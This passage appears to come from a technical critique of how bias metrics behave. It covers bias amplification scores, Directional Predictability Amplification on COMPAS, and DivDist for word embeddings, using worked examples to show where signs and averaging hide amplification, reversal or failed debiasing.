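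The label c drops out, leaving the average size of the changes, which is the same whether the model amplified the biases in its data or reduced them. Zhao and colleagues also publish the variance of Δ, but reversing the sign of every Δ leaves the variance unchanged, so it can't distinguish amplification from reduction either.

Tokas and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset about people with previous arrests. They trained a decision tree to predict whether each person would be arrested again within two years:

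| Group | Arrested again, data | Arrested again, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| Black | 55.8% | 51.3% |

The gap between the groups fell from 14.3 percentage points to 6.7, so the model reduced the association between race and rearrest. The rates moved by 3.0 and 4.5 points, an average of 3.8. Wang and Russakovsky's metric gives −0.038, while Multi gives +0.038, which looks like amplification. In the other direction, from rearrest to race, the two metrics give −0.078 and +0.078.

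The alternative that Tokas and colleagues propose, Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), measures how well a separate classifier can predict one label from the other. It has the same form as d when d comes from dividing by the sum:

DPA = (predictability in the model − predictability in the data) / (predictability in the model + predictability in the data)

The sign of DPA distinguishes amplification from reduction, but it cannot reveal a reversal. Suppose women appear in 70% of cooking images and 30% of other images, and the model predicts women in 30% of cooking images and 70% of the others. A classifier can guess gender from cooking with 70% accuracy in both the data and the predictions, so the basic formula gives 0. Tokas and colleagues also add random errors to the true labels to match the model's accuracy, which would make the score positive here. Wang and Russakovsky's metric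 gives −0.40, which shows that the association moved in the opposite direction but not that it moved too far. The share of women in cooking images started 0.20 above one half, so a correction stops helping at −0.40, where the share is 0.20 below one half.

### DivDist and employment

If embeddings reflect society, a good bias score should agree with outside data about it. Bommasani and Liang tested this with US employment figures for 104 professions. For the historical test, they averaged the scores over the professions in embeddings trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century and compared the averages with the labour statistics for the same decades. For the contemporary test, they compared each profession's score in a recent embedding with figures from the 2010 census. These are the rank correlations for gender:

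| Score | Across decades | Contemporary |
|---|---|---|
| DivDist | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg and colleagues, cosine | 0.758 | 0.633 |
| Garg and colleagues, straight-line distance | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.505 |
| Direct Bias | 0.261 | 0.047 |
| RIPA | 0.261 | 0.065 |
| MAC | −0.648 | 0.193 |

DivDist has the highest correlation across decades but only the fourth highest in the contemporary test. Bommasani and Liang attribute the weak results to the use of PCA. That explanation fits Direct Bias and RIPA, which use PCA, but it doesn't explain the correlation of 0.127 for straight-line distance, which averages vectors instead.

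The historical correlations are also based on little data. All seven values are consistent with a rank correlation over ten data points, one for each decade. Two quantities that both rise steadily over a century have a high rank correlation even if they are unrelated. This may explain the strongly negative result for MAC, which adds the two association strengths instead of subtracting them. If the overall level of the cosines drifted from one decade's embedding to the next, MAC would drift too. The contemporary test is more informative because it compares individual professions.

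The paper does not specify whether DivDist's scores had signs in these tests, and the evidence is mixed. DivDist's definition gives a distance, which is never negative, but the sanity check with "nurse" and "librarian" has signed values. So does a table that compares GPT-2's training data, internal vectors and generated text. One of its rows has a change of +0.176 from the data to the vectors, −0.166 from the vectors to the generated text and +0.010 overall. The first two changes add up to the third, as signed differences would but distances generally would not.

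However, the paper also reports correlations of 0.842 across decades and 0.369 in the contemporary test for race, with White, Hispanic and Asian as the groups. A single score for three groups can't be signed, so these correlations probably used distances. If the gender correlations were computed the same way, they probably used distances too.

The answer determines what the 0.42 means. Take five invented jobs:

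| Women's share of the job | d | \|d\| |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | +0.40 | 0.40 |

The embedding orders the jobs perfectly by women's share, so d has a rank correlation of 1 with that share. The rank correlation for |d| is 0, because |d| is high both for jobs dominated by women and for jobs dominated by men, and so can't show which gender dominates. If the employment figures are also expressed as distances from an even split, |d| can track how far one gender dominates, and in this example that correlation would be 1.

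If both sides of the comparison were signed, the 0.42 shows that the embedding reflects which jobs women and men do. If both were unsigned, it shows only that jobs dominated by one gender tend to have lopsided associations, possibly with the wrong gender. The historical test is even less able to distinguish signed from unsigned scores, because if most professions lean towards men, the averages of d and |d| follow almost the same trend, apart from the sign.

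DivDist did worse in the contemporary test than the cosine score of Garg and colleagues, which compares similar quantities. A missing sign might also explain this result, since dropping the sign can weaken the correlation between noisy quantities. But dividing by the sum could have lowered the correlation too, especially if some cosines were near zero or negative.

### DivDist's debiasing table

Bommasani and Liang also used DivDist to check whether debiasing works. For each method, they measured bias before and after with the score that earlier researchers had used and with DivDist. "Hard" methods remove the bias direction from the vectors completely, and "soft" ones remove it partially:

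| Method | Groups | Earlier score | DivDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, Bolukbasi and colleagues | Gender | 0.050 to 0.041 | 0.011 to 0.004 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | Gender | 0.191 to 0.083 | 0.009 to 0.016 |
| Soft, Manzini and colleagues | Gender | 0.330 to 0.197 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| Hard, Manzini and colleagues | Gender | 0.330 to 0.281 | 0.008 to 0.024 |
| Soft, Manzini and colleagues | Race | 0.026 to −0.055 | 0.018 to 0.018 |
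| Hard, Manzini and colleagues | Race | 0.026 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.023 |
| Soft, Manzini and colleagues | Religion | 0.253 to 0.126 | 0.023 to 0.024 |
| Hard, Manzini and colleagues | Religion | 0.253 to 0.217 | 0.023 to 0.074 |

Bommasani and Liang conclude that every method reduced the score it targeted, while seven of the eight results show more bias by DivDist. (One of the seven is unchanged to three decimal places.)

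The first half of this conclusion assumes that a lower score is better. In the fifth row, the soft method changed the earlier score from 0.026 to −0.055, which the table counts as a reduction. This score is a version of MAC that apparently averages cosines instead of cosine distances, so its ideal value is 0. The soft method therefore left it about twice as far from the ideal as before. The hard method's score of 0.005 is much closer to 0, even though it is higher than the soft method's.

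The DivDist column is harder to interpret because all its values are positive. If they are average distances, the rise from 0.008 to 0.024 means that the words moved further from an even split. That is evidence against the method, but it doesn't show whether the original leans grew, which would suggest that the method makes the bias worse, or reversed, which would suggest that it removes too much. Noise could also account for some of the smaller rises, because a method that only made the vectors less precise could raise the average distance.

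The gender values are also surprisingly small for average distances. In the sanity check, the six stereotyped professions have an average size of 0.107 in word2vec, about ten times the starting values here. Part of the gap arises because Bommasani and Liang chose those professions for their strong stereotypes. The gap would also make sense if the values here were averages of signed scores, since the signed average of the same six professions is 0.018.

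In that case, a rise might not mean more bias. Suppose half the professions score +0.12 and half score −0.10, for an average of +0.01. If debiasing changes these scores to +0.06 and −0.01, every profession is closer to neutral, but the average rises to +0.025. Likewise, the one apparent success, the fall from 0.011 to 0.004, could come from positive and negative scores cancelling more fully rather than from individual scores moving closer to zero. For gender, publishing both the signed average and the average absolute score for each row would distinguish these cases. Race and religion would need a signed residual for each group.
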